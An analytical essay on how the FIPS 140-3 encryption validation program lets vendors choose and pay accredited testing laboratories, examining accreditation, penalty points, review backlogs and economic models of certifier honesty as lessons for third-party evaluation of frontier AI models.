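# Accredited testing laboratories chosen and paid by the vendor, as a model for third-party evaluation of frontier AI

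## Accreditation, validation and who hires the tester

A company that wants to sell an encryption product to US federal agencies needs a certificate from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US and Canadian governments run together. The company chooses a private laboratory from those the program recognises and pays it to test the product against a government standard called FIPS 140-3 and write a report. Government reviewers read the report, question the laboratory, and issue the certificate if the answers satisfy them.

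The program's partners are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Vendors have long been free to choose their laboratory. NIST's *Application Package and Information*, a web page from 2007, includes this policy, as does its *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), under which a vendor submits its product to the accredited laboratory "of its choice". The laboratory tests the product's cryptographic module, which is the hardware, software or firmware that does the encrypting. The program began in 1995 and has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are currently active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* overview.

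The certificate matters because NIST treats data protected by unvalidated encryption as if it were plain text. A US agency that requires encryption must therefore use a validated module, and must stop using it if the program revokes its validation. A vendor without a certificate cannot sell its encryption to an agency for this purpose, however good the encryption is. In Canada, the Centre only recommends that government departments use validated modules.

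A vendor that wants to learn about its own product has every reason to hire the most thorough tester it can find, but one that needs a certificate has reason to prefer a tester that will help it get one quickly. Many vendors presumably want both.

### First, second and third parties

Before the CMVP, each government office evaluated encryption products itself, so every office needed some expertise and vendors had to support each evaluation separately. The program replaced these evaluations with one assessment that any agency could rely on, and moved the testing from the buyer to a third party.

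*Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines three kinds of testing by who does it. First-party testing is done by the organisation that provides the product. Second-party testing is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. Third-party testing is done by an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

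These definitions do not depend on who pays. ISO/IEC warns readers not to confuse "party" in this sense with the parties to a contract, and defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. An outside consultant who acts for a company and under its control is therefore still a first party. A laboratory with its own management and many clients is a third party, even if the company under test pays the bill. The definitions do not settle whether a laboratory that earns most of its income from one vendor is a third party. It takes no orders from that vendor, but it would be odd to call it free of the vendor's influence.

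A third-party tester is not necessarily the most trustworthy one, either. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include government purchasing offices and regulators who protect consumers, because they are on the user's side. Such a tester is biased, but toward finding faults. The CMVP's government reviewers work on behalf of agencies that will use the modules, so on this reading they look more like a second party than a third, which is arguably a strength of the program.

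How much independence a testing program needs depends on its purpose. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise US agencies to choose among first, second and third parties according to risk. An agency should weigh how much harm a faulty product could do, whether penalties deter companies from selling one, and whether a recall would get it off the market. If the potential harm is small and the penalties are effective, the maker's own declaration may be enough. They do not list who pays the assessor as a factor in this choice.

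### Testing, certifying and accrediting

Three separate acts stand behind a CMVP certificate, and everyday talk of "certified labs" and "approved products" runs them together.

Testing establishes facts about a product by following a set procedure. It produces evidence and nothing more. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, are careful to keep it apart from attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements, which someone makes afterwards on the strength of the evidence. In the CMVP the attestation goes by the name of validation, and the government office that reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate is the validation authority. (ISO/IEC gives the word "validation" a different meaning, so the usage here is the CMVP's own.)

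ISO/IEC defines accreditation as a third-party attestation that a body, here the testing laboratory, is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific tasks. The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is also part of NIST, accredits CMVP laboratories. It considers the CMVP's recommendation on each applicant, then makes the decision itself.

Accreditors examine laboratories periodically but do not vouch for individual reports. An accredited laboratory is also not necessarily a third party, because manufacturers can get their own testing laboratories accredited. In its criteria for judging conflicts of interest, the Italian accreditation body ACCREDIA (2022) accepts in-house laboratories that test only for their own company, provided they have assessed the risk. It makes an exception for construction products regulated under EU law.

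### Competence and impartiality in ISO/IEC 17025

NVLAP judges laboratories against its own handbooks and ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Most of the standard, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (ISO/IEC, 2017), concerns competence. It covers staff, premises and equipment, tracing measurements to recognised references, and checking methods before use. It also covers the uncertainty of results, technical records, and handling complaints and faulty work. The clauses on resources and process run to about fourteen pages.

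The clause on impartiality requires a laboratory to organise its work to safeguard impartiality, and its managers to commit to this. The laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks to impartiality, including those that arise from its finances and contracts, and be able to show how it eliminates or minimises any it finds.

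ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, does not forbid payment by the client. A ban would be hard to imagine, since commercial laboratories depend on customers' fees. Under the standard's definition, a laboratory with a conflict of interest can still be impartial if it resolves the conflict so that it doesn't harm the work. The drafters took this definition from a related standard for certification bodies, but removed "independence" from its list of terms close in meaning to impartiality.

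ACCREDIA's criteria treat it as "admissible" for a laboratory to earn a significant part of its revenue from certain customers, if it manages the situation with a risk analysis. Potential clients may also own the laboratory, and an owner may even be its main client, provided there is a risk assessment. ACCREDIA does not accept, among other things, managers who have made no formal commitment to impartiality, or a risk analysis that nobody updated after a change in the company's structure. A laboratory can apparently depend heavily on one client as long as it documents this in a risk analysis.

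Other accreditors may be stricter than the Italian one, and the CMVP adds its own bans, such as one on testing a module in which the laboratory has an ownership interest. Under the international standard alone, however, the laboratory identifies and manages its own conflicts of interest, and the accreditor checks that it has done so. The official definition of accreditation that Carnahan and Phelps quoted in 2018 referred only to competence. ISO/IEC added impartiality and consistent operation in 2020.

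### Four questions about any testing arrangement

Words like "accredited" and "third-party" leave a good deal open. Four plainer questions get closer to how an arrangement works:

1. Who chooses the tester?
2. Who pays the tester?
3. Who accredits the tester?
4. Who checks the result again?

For the CMVP the vendor chooses, the vendor pays, NVLAP accredits, and the validation authority reviews the laboratory's report.

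Whoever chooses the laboratory usually also pays it, but the two roles can be separated. A government could assign laboratories by rota and still bill the vendor. The laboratories would still depend on vendors' money, but no vendor could punish a strict report by taking its next product elsewhere. In principle, then, letting vendors choose the laboratory seems more dangerous than letting them pay it, and a reform that changed only who pays might achieve less than it appears to.

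Some answers to the last question are much stronger than others. Reading a report is a weaker check than a backcheck, in which someone else tests the same thing again to find out whether the first report was true. A reviewer who has only the report can catch gaps, contradictions and unsupported claims, but will probably miss a test that the laboratory did badly and wrote up well. Some other US programs do recheck products after approval. The Federal Communications Commission, as Carnahan and Phelps describe, requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market and check them, although the certifiers do this rechecking themselves. The Consumer Product Safety Commission combines third-party testing of children's products with market surveillance, penalties and recalls.

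### Want of skill and want of independence

A test report can omit a fault because the tester did not know how to find it or had a reason not to find it.

Lack of skill and bias toward the client produce different errors. Unskilled testers fail some sound products and pass some faulty ones, while biased testers err in the client's favour. In practice, honest mistakes will also tend to favour the client, because a vendor will contest a wrongful fail but has no reason to contest a wrongful pass. Training and better methods help testers who cannot find faults, but not those who would rather not look. If anything, skill makes it easier for a biased tester to avoid the tests that would reveal faults.

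Accreditation mainly assesses skill. Under NIST's *Cryptographic and Security Testing LAP*, the accreditation program for these laboratories, a laboratory must employ at least two testers who have passed an examination, must successfully test a trial module, and must stay below a limit on the error points that the CMVP assigns to its reports. The trial module has no client who wants it to pass, so testing it well shows ability but gives little indication of what the laboratory will do when a finding would upset a customer. The error points are better evidence of this because they come from real reports for paying clients, but they count only the errors that reviewers can see.

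Skill and independence are partly connected, however. CMVP testers work from a document that sets out, for each requirement, what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. More exact instructions leave testers less room to interpret a requirement leniently. If competent laboratories nearly always reached the same verdict on the same module, a vendor would gain little from choosing its tester, unless the tester could do less than the instructions required without being caught.

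Where they do, clients may engage in laboratory shopping, which means choosing a tester because they expect a favourable result from it. Even if every laboratory is honest and none changes how it tests, certificates become easier to get when clients drift toward the more lenient laboratories. Catering is when a laboratory bends its results to win or keep clients. An accreditor can counter shopping by narrowing the honest differences between laboratories. It counters catering mainly by threatening to suspend a laboratory, which would then lose its business in the program. How much this threat deters catering depends on how likely someone is to notice the bending, and therefore on the answer to the fourth question.

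Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, already choose the outside evaluators who test those models, and lawmakers are considering licences for such evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would have the government license "independent verification organizations" and require each of the largest AI developers to retain one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under that wording, the developer would hire its own evaluator, as an encryption vendor hires its testing laboratory.

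## The cryptographic program's rules for its laboratories

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describe the steps from contract to certificate in version 2.4 of their management manual, dated May 2025. Some details have probably changed since, because by November 2026 the program's public list of pending modules used new names for several stages.

### From contract to certificate

The vendor signs a contract with a laboratory, hands over its documentation, and either delivers the module or prepares it for testing on its own premises. From then on, NIST gives official guidance about that module only through the laboratory, so the vendor depends heavily on the laboratory to know what the reviewers will want. If the vendor and the laboratory deadlock over a testing question, the vendor may write to the program directly, but it must copy the laboratory.

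The requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which covers eleven areas and has four increasingly strict security levels. A companion standard, which testers work from, restates every requirement as an assertion, a statement that must be true of the module. For each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must provide and the steps the tester must follow. The laboratory must respond to each step separately, without referring to its response to another. A certified tester must perform or witness all the tests, and the laboratory needs the program's approval before departing from the prescribed tests.

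Some of this work requires little judgment. For example, a related program checks each encryption algorithm by comparing its output with known answers. The module's entropy source, which supplies the randomness for its keys, needs separate validation. Other requirements take more interpretation, and laboratories must also follow implementation guidance that NIST revises as older algorithms lose approval.

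When a laboratory finds a fault, it tells the vendor, which corrects the module or the paperwork and submits it again. They can repeat this until everything passes, and the laboratory sends its report only after that. NIST also penalises laboratories that submit modules which do not conform, so almost every report the government receives is a pass.

This cycle of testing and repair is arguably the program's greatest contribution to security, because vendors fix faults before any agency uses the product. But it leaves outsiders no record of the faults. The program publishes a list of modules under test, but vendors choose whether to appear on it, and NIST does not know whether a report on any of them will follow. If a vendor left a strict laboratory after a bad finding and took the same module to another, the reviewers would have no obvious way of knowing. Outsiders also cannot compare laboratories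 by how often they fail a product.

Reviewers do not start on a report until NIST has received its fee, and the report then waits in a queue. For example, the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, which takes regular snapshots of the public list, shows Intel's FNIC Control Plane module waiting for review on 7 June 2025 and for 250 days afterwards. The review took about 50 days, and the laboratory took another 40 days to reply to the reviewers' comments. A day later, on 14 May 2026, the module moved to finalization, where the program confirms the details for the certificate. The wait for review took up nearly three-quarters of those eleven months.

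Reviewers from both governments normally examine each report. They send comments to the laboratory, which consults the vendor if necessary and resubmits the whole package with its answers. This repeats until the reviewers are satisfied. They work from the report, the module's security policy and other supporting documents, and do not normally test the module themselves.

The program puts a module on hold if the laboratory does not answer comments within 90 days, and drops it after 180 unless the laboratory has justified the delay. It may also drop a module still unfinished two years after its review began. The vendor must then start again and pay a new fee.

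A certificate normally lasts five years and covers one version of the module. If the vendor changes the module without going back through the program, the validation no longer holds. Buyers, competitors and academics can write to the program if they think a validated module falls short of the standard. The program forwards the complaint to the laboratory that tested the module, which assesses it and may consult the vendor. Officials then review the laboratory's reasoning. This is efficient because the laboratory knows the module best, but it makes the laboratory the first judge of its own alleged mistake. If the flaw is real, the two governments decide whether to revoke the validation, attach a warning to it or do nothing, and they may tell NVLAP, the accreditor, that the laboratory seems to lack the necessary skills.

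Outside scrutiny is even weaker for modules under US arms export controls. NIST reviews these without its Canadian partner, and the public entry omits the module and vendor names.

### Fees, waiting times and the number of laboratories

NIST charges between $16,000 and $19,000 for a full submission, depending on the security level, the same in 2026 as in 2025. In late 2019 the range was $8,000 to $10,000. NIST charges $5,500 for an update to a validated module and the same for validating a new entropy source. The Canadian Centre charges nothing. NIST bills the laboratory, which presumably passes the cost on to the vendor.

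The laboratories' own prices are harder to find, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) tells vendors to ask each laboratory for them. Without published prices, outsiders cannot easily check whether the cheaper laboratories do less testing.

The same page gives no count of accredited laboratories and refers readers to NVLAP's online directory. The number is sometimes given as twenty-one, but the directory is the place to check the current count.

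Waiting has probably cost many vendors more than the fees have. Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, tracks the government's part of the process in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The wait for modules under FIPS 140-3 rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024, while modules under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, took about 400 days throughout. These figures exclude the laboratory's testing time.

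### How a laboratory gets and keeps its accreditation

The CMVP itself sets an examination that a laboratory's testers, its technical reviewers and the people who sign its submissions must all pass. The exam has about a hundred questions on the standard and how to test against it, from physical security to how a module creates, stores and erases its keys. All of them must retake it every four years, or sooner after a major change such as a new version of the standard.

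Once two testers have passed, an assessment team visits the laboratory for two or three working days. The team usually has a lead assessor from NVLAP and one or more technical assessors who represent the CMVP, none of whom may have a conflict of interest with the laboratory. NVLAP visits again after the laboratory's first year and every two years after that. It can also visit unannounced, at random or for cause. These visits are officials' best opportunity to examine the laboratory's own records as well as its reports, though a few days every two years leave little time for any one module.

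The team may also give an applicant a trial module to test, and the CMVP judges the laboratory's competence from the resulting report. An applicant that does not complete the whole process within a year has to start again.

After its first year, an accredited laboratory must submit at least two test reports every twelve months so that officials can monitor the quality of its work. The reports must be about vendors' products, so a laboratory that too few vendors hire can lose its accreditation. In principle, this could happen to a laboratory with a reputation for being strict, although the minimum of two reports a year is low.

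NVLAP's handbook for these laboratories gives four grounds for suspension:

- reports that are incorrect, invalid or deficient
- the loss of key technical staff
- failure to correct problems found during a visit
- too few reports

A suspended laboratory cannot submit new work, and the program may put the laboratory's pending modules on hold. NVLAP asks the laboratory for a plan to correct the problems and may require another visit and another trial module.

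### What a laboratory may not test and what it may write

A laboratory may not test a module if it designed, built or coded any part of it, wrote original documentation for it, or has any ownership or other vested interest in it. It also may not own any part of the vendor. The laboratory and the vendor must have completely separate management, and the laboratory must deal with the vendor under contract, as it does with other clients.

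These rules deal with laboratories that would be judging their own work or property. They do not limit how much of a laboratory's income may come from one vendor, or how many of a vendor's products it may test in a row.

The rules are looser for algorithm testing. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (2025) clarifies the definition of a "first-party" laboratory, one that belongs to the company whose product it tests or shares a controlling owner with it. NVLAP's handbook allows such laboratories to test algorithms if they are organisationally independent of the rest of the company. The risk is smaller than it sounds because the tests compare an algorithm's output with known answers, which leaves a lenient tester little room to pass a faulty one.

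The program also lets laboratories write some of the documents that the standard expects from the vendor. These include the security policy, the guides for administrators and other users, a report on the entropy source, and the finite state model, which describes the module's states and how it moves between them. The laboratory must compile them from the vendor's existing material about a finished module. It must also keep a record that traces its text to the vendor's sources, and tell the program which documents it wrote.

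There is a practical case for this, since laboratories know what reviewers look for and a well-organised document saves everyone a round of comments. But reorganising documentation is hard to keep separate from creating it. The vendor's source code counts as existing documentation, so a laboratory may derive a state model partly from code. It will have to settle points that the vendor left vague, and then test the module against a model it drew up itself. It presumably charges for the writing too, which gives it a second reason to keep the client happy.

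NIST's *Testing Laboratories* (2017) adds four principles of proper conduct. A laboratory must keep its accreditation, not misrepresent what the accreditation covers, act legally and honestly, and act ethically. These principles are too general to help a tester whose client is pressing for a pass.

### Penalty points

When a report takes up too much of the reviewers' time, NIST can charge the laboratory an extra fee, which is $3,000 or $4,000 for a full submission. NIST can also give the laboratory points if it made errors.

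| Points | Kind of problem | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Excessive demands on reviewers, without error | An unusually large or complex submission; a new technology |
| 1 | Basic process errors | Missing documents; submission to the wrong address |
| 2–3 | Significant quality errors | Too many comments or unproductive rounds; ignoring published guidance; unannounced changes to the module |
| 4 | Severe process errors or misuse | Mishandling sensitive information; sending an unfinished report to hold a place in the queue |
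| 5 | Security non-conformance or misrepresentation | A flaw that would typically require changes to the module's code; purposely misleading information |

If a laboratory collects 12 or more points within two years, the CMVP will recommend that NVLAP suspend the laboratory's accreditation for module testing. NVLAP makes the final decision. At 6 points, the CMVP advises the laboratory to recheck its reports that are awaiting review. The CMVP may hold these reports for up to 30 days so that the laboratory can correct them before review.

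Two security non-conformances make 10 points, so a laboratory can have two in two years and stay under the limit if nothing else goes wrong. A third would put it over, at 15. Four poorly documented reports, at 3 points each, would also be enough to reach the limit, even if the laboratory had never passed an insecure module. Repeat offences may receive more points than the table gives, up to a maximum of 5.

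The limit applies to a laboratory's total points rather than its points per report, so it is much stricter for busy laboratories. A laboratory that submits the minimum of four reports in two years would exceed 12 points if three of them had a security non-conformance, but so would one that submits sixty, for which three is 5 per cent of its reports. Using a total makes sense if the aim is to limit the number of unsafe modules in use, but it is a poor way to identify the least reliable laboratory.

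The deterrent also depends on how often reviewers catch faults. Suppose, for illustration, that they catch one security non-conformance in ten. A laboratory that let such faults through would, on average, submit about thirty faulty modules before the third detection put it over the limit. It would probably keep its accreditation unless it submitted them all within about two years. If reviewers caught half, the average would be six. The true proportion is hard to know unless someone retests a sample of validated modules.

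A laboratory can also receive points for faults found after validation, so it has to consider what researchers and its client's competitors might find, as well as reviewers. However, the 5-point category covers both honest oversights and deliberate misrepresentations. NVLAP can separately suspend a laboratory that violates the terms of its accreditation, which may be the more serious threat to a dishonest one.

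The rules on points do not provide for publishing a laboratory's total. Publishing it would help agencies judge how much to rely on a certificate and let honest vendors avoid careless laboratories. Suspensions are also hard for outsiders to identify. The program may mark a suspended laboratory's modules as "On Hold" in the public queue, but an unpaid fee or a slow reply can lead to the same status. The manual does not name any laboratory that has reached 12 points, but a manual would not normally include that information, so it is unclear whether NVLAP has ever suspended a laboratory over its points.

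### Lenient testing and clean reports

A lenient laboratory gives a vendor fewer faults to repair before submission, but the faults it lets through can delay the program's review. Each round of comments can take weeks. If reviewers find a non-conformance, the program may put the module on hold, and if the fix requires new code, the laboratory will have to test the module again. An extra fee of $4,000 is trivial compared with months of lost sales to government agencies.

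The company Geomys has described how a laboratory's omission delayed its effort to validate the encryption module of the programming language Go. Geomys first needed approval for its entropy source, and NIST's comments on that submission concerned data that the laboratory had apparently never asked Geomys to collect. Geomys had relied on the laboratory's guidance because the test procedures did not seem to be public. It could not submit the module itself until the problem was solved. A vendor with that experience would presumably look for a better-informed laboratory next time.

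Government review thus gives vendors a reason to choose careful laboratories, which makes their freedom to choose less dangerous. But a good report can hide a poor test, so a vendor with no interest in security would do best with a laboratory that writes flawless reports and looks no harder for faults than it has to.

This leaves very little room in algorithm testing and probably much more in source code review, where a tester who spent an hour and one who spent a week could write much the same paragraph. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in a paper on automating the program, write that the CMVP "validates third-party assertions" about modules. This accurately describes the government's role, and it means that the government largely relies on the laboratory's word for the observations behind those assertions.

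### A review short of staff

Reviewers can restrain laboratories only if they have time to read closely. Lawlor (2025), in a conference presentation for the security-testing company Lightship, estimated that the whole program had about 15 "resources", presumably meaning people. On 24 September 2025, the government's process held 236 modules, or about 16 per person by that estimate, and laboratories had listed another 243 as under test. The program had issued seven validations in August and September. Lightship has an interest in faster reviews, and the staffing figure is an outsider's guess, but the number of modules comes from the public lists.

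Vendors also faced a deadline, because certificates under FIPS 140-2 were to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. From then on, agencies could use those modules only in existing systems, so vendors that wanted to sell to agencies for new systems needed a certificate under FIPS 140-3, where the waits were longest.

The program's first large remedy was the interim certificate. From June 2024, the program issued validations lasting two years instead of five for modules whose reports had arrived before 1 January 2024. NIST says the option "greatly ramped up" the processing of submissions, but Lawlor judges that it did not significantly shorten waiting times. Both could be right, since the interim certificates may have cleared many of the oldest reports while doing much less for vendors that submitted later.

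If the program saved time on interim certificates by having reviewers read the laboratories' reports less closely, the government was relying more on the laboratories' honesty, although the certificates' shorter life limits how long a mistake can stand. The time savings may also be partly temporary, because the earliest interim certificates were due to expire in June 2026, and vendors that wanted to keep selling those modules would then need further validation.

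Officials can also skim a waiting report for common problems and send a poor one back with general remarks, and the report keeps its place in the queue. This saves reviewers from detailed work on bad submissions and gives the laboratory an early chance to correct them.

The shortage has also affected the supply of laboratories. On 9 March 2026, NVLAP and the CMVP stopped accepting applications from new ones because the CMVP lacked the resources to assess applicants promptly, according to NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026). The pause covers every application received since 1 January 2025, and NVLAP offered to discuss refunds of application fees. The bulletin gives no date for reopening.

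The pause could make laboratories more or less lenient. Existing laboratories no longer need to worry that a newcomer will win clients by being more accommodating, and their accreditation is worth more because others cannot obtain it, so they should fear suspension more. But the pause also makes it harder for the program to suspend them. If it suspended a large laboratory now, the clients would have to crowd into the remaining ones, and no new laboratory could take up the work. Officials might well hesitate, and the laboratories can presumably foresee this.

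NIST's longer-term answer is to automate parts of the submission and review process, through a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The paper by Celi and colleagues has co-authors from the testing laboratory atsec and from the vendors Cisco and Amazon Web Services, so the parties under review are helping to design the project. The project put a demonstration server online in 2025, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*. In 2026 NIST published a draft guide and took comments on it until 1 June. Its announcement of the draft, *New Publication*, lists structured test evidence, standard submission protocols and modern computing infrastructure as ways to speed up the work.

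Software should be good at finding missing answers and contradictions, which would free reviewers for questions that need judgment. Whether it will also make lenient testing harder depends on what the laboratories have to submit. Requiring raw test output would help, because convincing logs are harder to fabricate than a reassuring paragraph. If laboratories only enter their conclusions in a standard format, the program will process their claims faster but learn no more about the modules.

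By late 2026 the queue looked much better. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 contains 182 modules, 54 fewer than fourteen months earlier. Only 12 of the 174 modules it names were waiting for a review to begin. Eight of those had been waiting for less than a month, and the other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025.

Most of the named modules had moved to later stages. Reviewers were reading the reports on 72, the first of which had entered that stage on 30 July. Another 70 were in rounds of comments, and the laboratory had to act next on 50 of these. A further 15 awaited resubmission. None was marked as on hold.

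sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for Entrust's Authority Security Kernel, for example, shows that the module joined the queue on 15 June 2026, and NIST's November list shows it back with the laboratory for comments by 13 November. A year earlier, the Intel module had waited 250 days for its review to start.

The long wait for a first review has therefore mostly ended, and laboratories and their clients now account for much of the remaining delay. It is less clear how the program shortened the wait. It may have added reviewers, improved its software or reviewed submissions less carefully, and only the last of these would make it easier for a lenient laboratory to escape notice.

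## What economic models predict when the tested party picks the tester

A laboratory that might get away with lenient testing still has to decide whether it is worth the risk. Economists have modelled this decision mostly for credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, because borrowers choose and pay the agencies that rate them. The models apply fairly well to testing laboratories. The main difference is that a rating agency publishes its own opinion, while a CMVP laboratory needs government reviewers to accept its report.

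### When a lenient pass pays

Suppose a laboratory finds a fault that the vendor would need months to repair, and the vendor hints that it will take its next products elsewhere if the laboratory insists. Overlooking the fault pays if

future profit from the client > chance of detection × loss if caught.

Suppose a laboratory will lose a client worth $200,000 in future profit unless it is lenient, and the chance of its leniency being detected is 10 per cent. If caught, it loses the $1.5 million of profit it expects from all its clients, including this one. The expected loss from leniency is $150,000, which is less than the $200,000 it would lose by being strict, so the laboratory earns more by being lenient. These figures are invented, and changing any of them can reverse the result.

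| Case | Client's future profit | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200,000 | 10% | $1.5 million | $150,000 | Overlook the fault |
| Better detection | $200,000 | 20% | $1.5 million | $300,000 | Insist on a repair |
| Larger loss | $200,000 | 10% | $3 million | $300,000 | Insist on a repair |
| Smaller client | $50,000 | 10% | $1.5 million | $150,000 | Insist on a repair |
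| Much larger client, much better detection | $1 million | 50% | $1.5 million | $750,000 | Overlook the fault |

If refusing to be lenient always loses the client and getting caught always ruins the laboratory, honest testing is more profitable only when the chance of detection exceeds the client's share of the laboratory's expected profit. In the starting case that share is about 13 per cent. But vendors don't always carry out threats to leave. If this one would leave only half the time, leniency would gain the laboratory $100,000 on average, less than the expected loss from getting caught, so honest testing would be more profitable. The calculation also leaves out conscience, which presumably keeps many testers honest most of the time.

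In the CMVP, a laboratory's loss from being caught depends on how often reviewers have caught it before. Two 5-point findings in two years still leave it below the suspension threshold of 12, so the first causes little more than some delay and a smaller margin for later mistakes.

Suppose a laboratory with no points overlooks one serious fault for each of three $200,000 clients within two years. Reviewers would have to catch all three faults to put it over the limit. If they have a 10 per cent chance of catching each fault, the chance of catching all three is 1 in 1,000. Even at 50 per cent, it is only 1 in 8, which makes the laboratory's expected loss $187,500, compared with $600,000 of business from the three clients. If a single detection meant suspension, the chance of suspension at 50 per cent would be 7 in 8, and the expected loss would exceed the value of that business.

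Such a rule would also ruin laboratories for one honest oversight, which is a good reason not to have it. NIST (2015) introduced the points into the accreditation rules to monitor "technical proficiency", not mainly to catch dishonesty. Since April 2023, NVLAP has counted them over an ongoing two-year period (NIST, 2023), so a laboratory near the limit can presumably lower its total by being careful for a while.

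The example probably overstates the temptation. Most laboratories will receive some points for ordinary errors, which will move them closer to suspension, and NVLAP can also suspend them on other grounds.

### Honesty as an investment

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a market without penalty points, where a certifier caught lying loses only its future business. In each period, a new producer arrives with one product, whose quality only the producer knows. A certifier can test the product for a fee and report the result truthfully, or it can take a bribe, skip the test and declare the product excellent. Buyers discover the real quality after using the product, and if the certifier lied, they never believe it again.

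A bribe in Strausz's model can take forms other than cash, such as the lucrative side contracts that the accounting firm Andersen allegedly received from Enron, whose accounts it had approved. A vendor could likewise reward a testing laboratory with the contract to test its next module. The model also covers a tester that saves itself the work of testing properly. In 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had done 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease. Strausz writes that the laboratory did this mainly to cut its costs.

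Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with p the certifier's fee and c its cost of testing. Let λ be the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier, and δ the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. The certifier stays honest if

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c).

The left side is the largest bribe a producer would pay, minus what is lost in transferring it. On the right, 1 − 2p is the share of producers who buy a test at fee p, p − c is the profit on each test, and δ / (1 − δ) converts one period's profit into the discounted total for all later periods.

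If testing costs nothing and bribes keep their full value, honesty is possible only if δ, the value today of a dollar received next period, is at least about 0.85. If a test costs 0.2, a fifth of what a perfect product sells for, the minimum rises to 0.93.

This depends on buyers always discovering a lie, which is a strong assumption for encryption, where a flaw can stay hidden for years. If buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the minimum δ with free testing would be 0.98 instead of 0.85. A market with frequent new products could still meet that minimum, because a period is only the time from one product to the next. The assumption that a single discovered lie ends the certifier's business is probably harder to satisfy, and the CMVP's rules are much more lenient than that.

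In Strausz's model, the fee that best protects honesty is higher than the one a monopolist would choose for profit. At a high fee, more decent products go untested, so buyers think better of untested products and pay more for them. A producer then has less to gain from a false certificate. When vendors complain that testing is expensive, part of the fee may be helping to keep the laboratory honest.

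Strausz also finds that honesty is easiest to sustain with a single certifier, because the gain from one lie stays the same while the future business at risk grows with market share. If two certifiers split the work equally, the minimum δ needed for honesty in the free-testing case rises from 0.85 to 0.92. On this reasoning, a program with about twenty laboratories has weakened each laboratory's reputational motive to be honest to get shorter waits and lower prices.

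Strausz doubts the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated accounting from consulting in the United States after Enron collapsed, for a similar reason. The separation removed future profits that an honest auditor could have looked forward to. But those profits often came from the client under audit, so they also increased what the auditor could lose by displeasing that client. They therefore appear on both sides of the simple inequality above.

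Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier is less vulnerable to bribery when it reveals less precise information. A vendor will presumably pay less for a false "pass" than for a false "best in class". This argument favours the CMVP's certificates, which give each module a security level but do not rank it against its rivals.

### Competition between raters

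*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds a feature that Strausz leaves out: the client can see a result before deciding whether to use it. A rating agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

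Issuers don't want to buy bad ratings, so a rating agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. It inflates the rating if the fee exceeds the chance that the investment defaults multiplied by the future profit the agency would then lose through damage to its reputation. This is the same inequality as the laboratory's, with the fee as the gain.

Competition does harm even when every agency is honest. With two truthful agencies, an issuer that receives one good rating and one bad one can publish only the good one and sell at a high price to trusting investors. With a single agency, it has only one chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore find that a truthful monopoly serves the market better than a truthful duopoly. They also find that two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, so a regulator should prefer a monopoly only with reason to think it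 will be honest. If issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies, competition would no longer do harm, because neither agency's fee would depend on its verdict and issuers could not pick between them.

The result holds only if there are a fair number of trusting buyers, and regulation can create them. Bolton and colleagues point out that a fund manager who may only buy highly rated bonds has little reason to check the rating. A US agency that must buy validated encryption is in a similar position, regardless of what its engineers think of the laboratory.

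Under their remedy, the issuer pays before it learns the result, every rating becomes public, and a regulator oversees the agency's methods. They include the oversight because an agency paid in advance might otherwise do as little work as possible.

Even a CMVP laboratory that is sure of its fee for one module could worry about winning the next contract, and Bolton and colleagues concede that repeated dealings could bring back the old incentive. Of the other two parts, the CMVP has one, detailed test methods, but lacks the other, a public record of failed or abandoned tests.

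Another remedy is to let testers publish results that the vendor did not request. Wang and Xu (2015), in *Race to the Top*, find that competition increases rating inflation when raters work only at the issuer's request, but reduces it when they can also publish unsolicited ratings. For encryption, other laboratories would need access to modules and someone to pay for the tests.

Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, conclude that society does better when sellers initiate certification than when buyers do, because a seller who asks for a test signals confidence in the product. However, a vendor could request and pay for a test without choosing who does it, so their argument supports voluntary testing much more than it supports letting vendors pick the laboratory.

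### Honest laboratories and a choosy client

In Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model of ratings shopping, agencies report truthfully what they find. Issuers still profit from choosing which ratings to show, because ratings of the same bond differ and some investors do not account for that choice. Issuers gain more from shopping when ratings are less precise.

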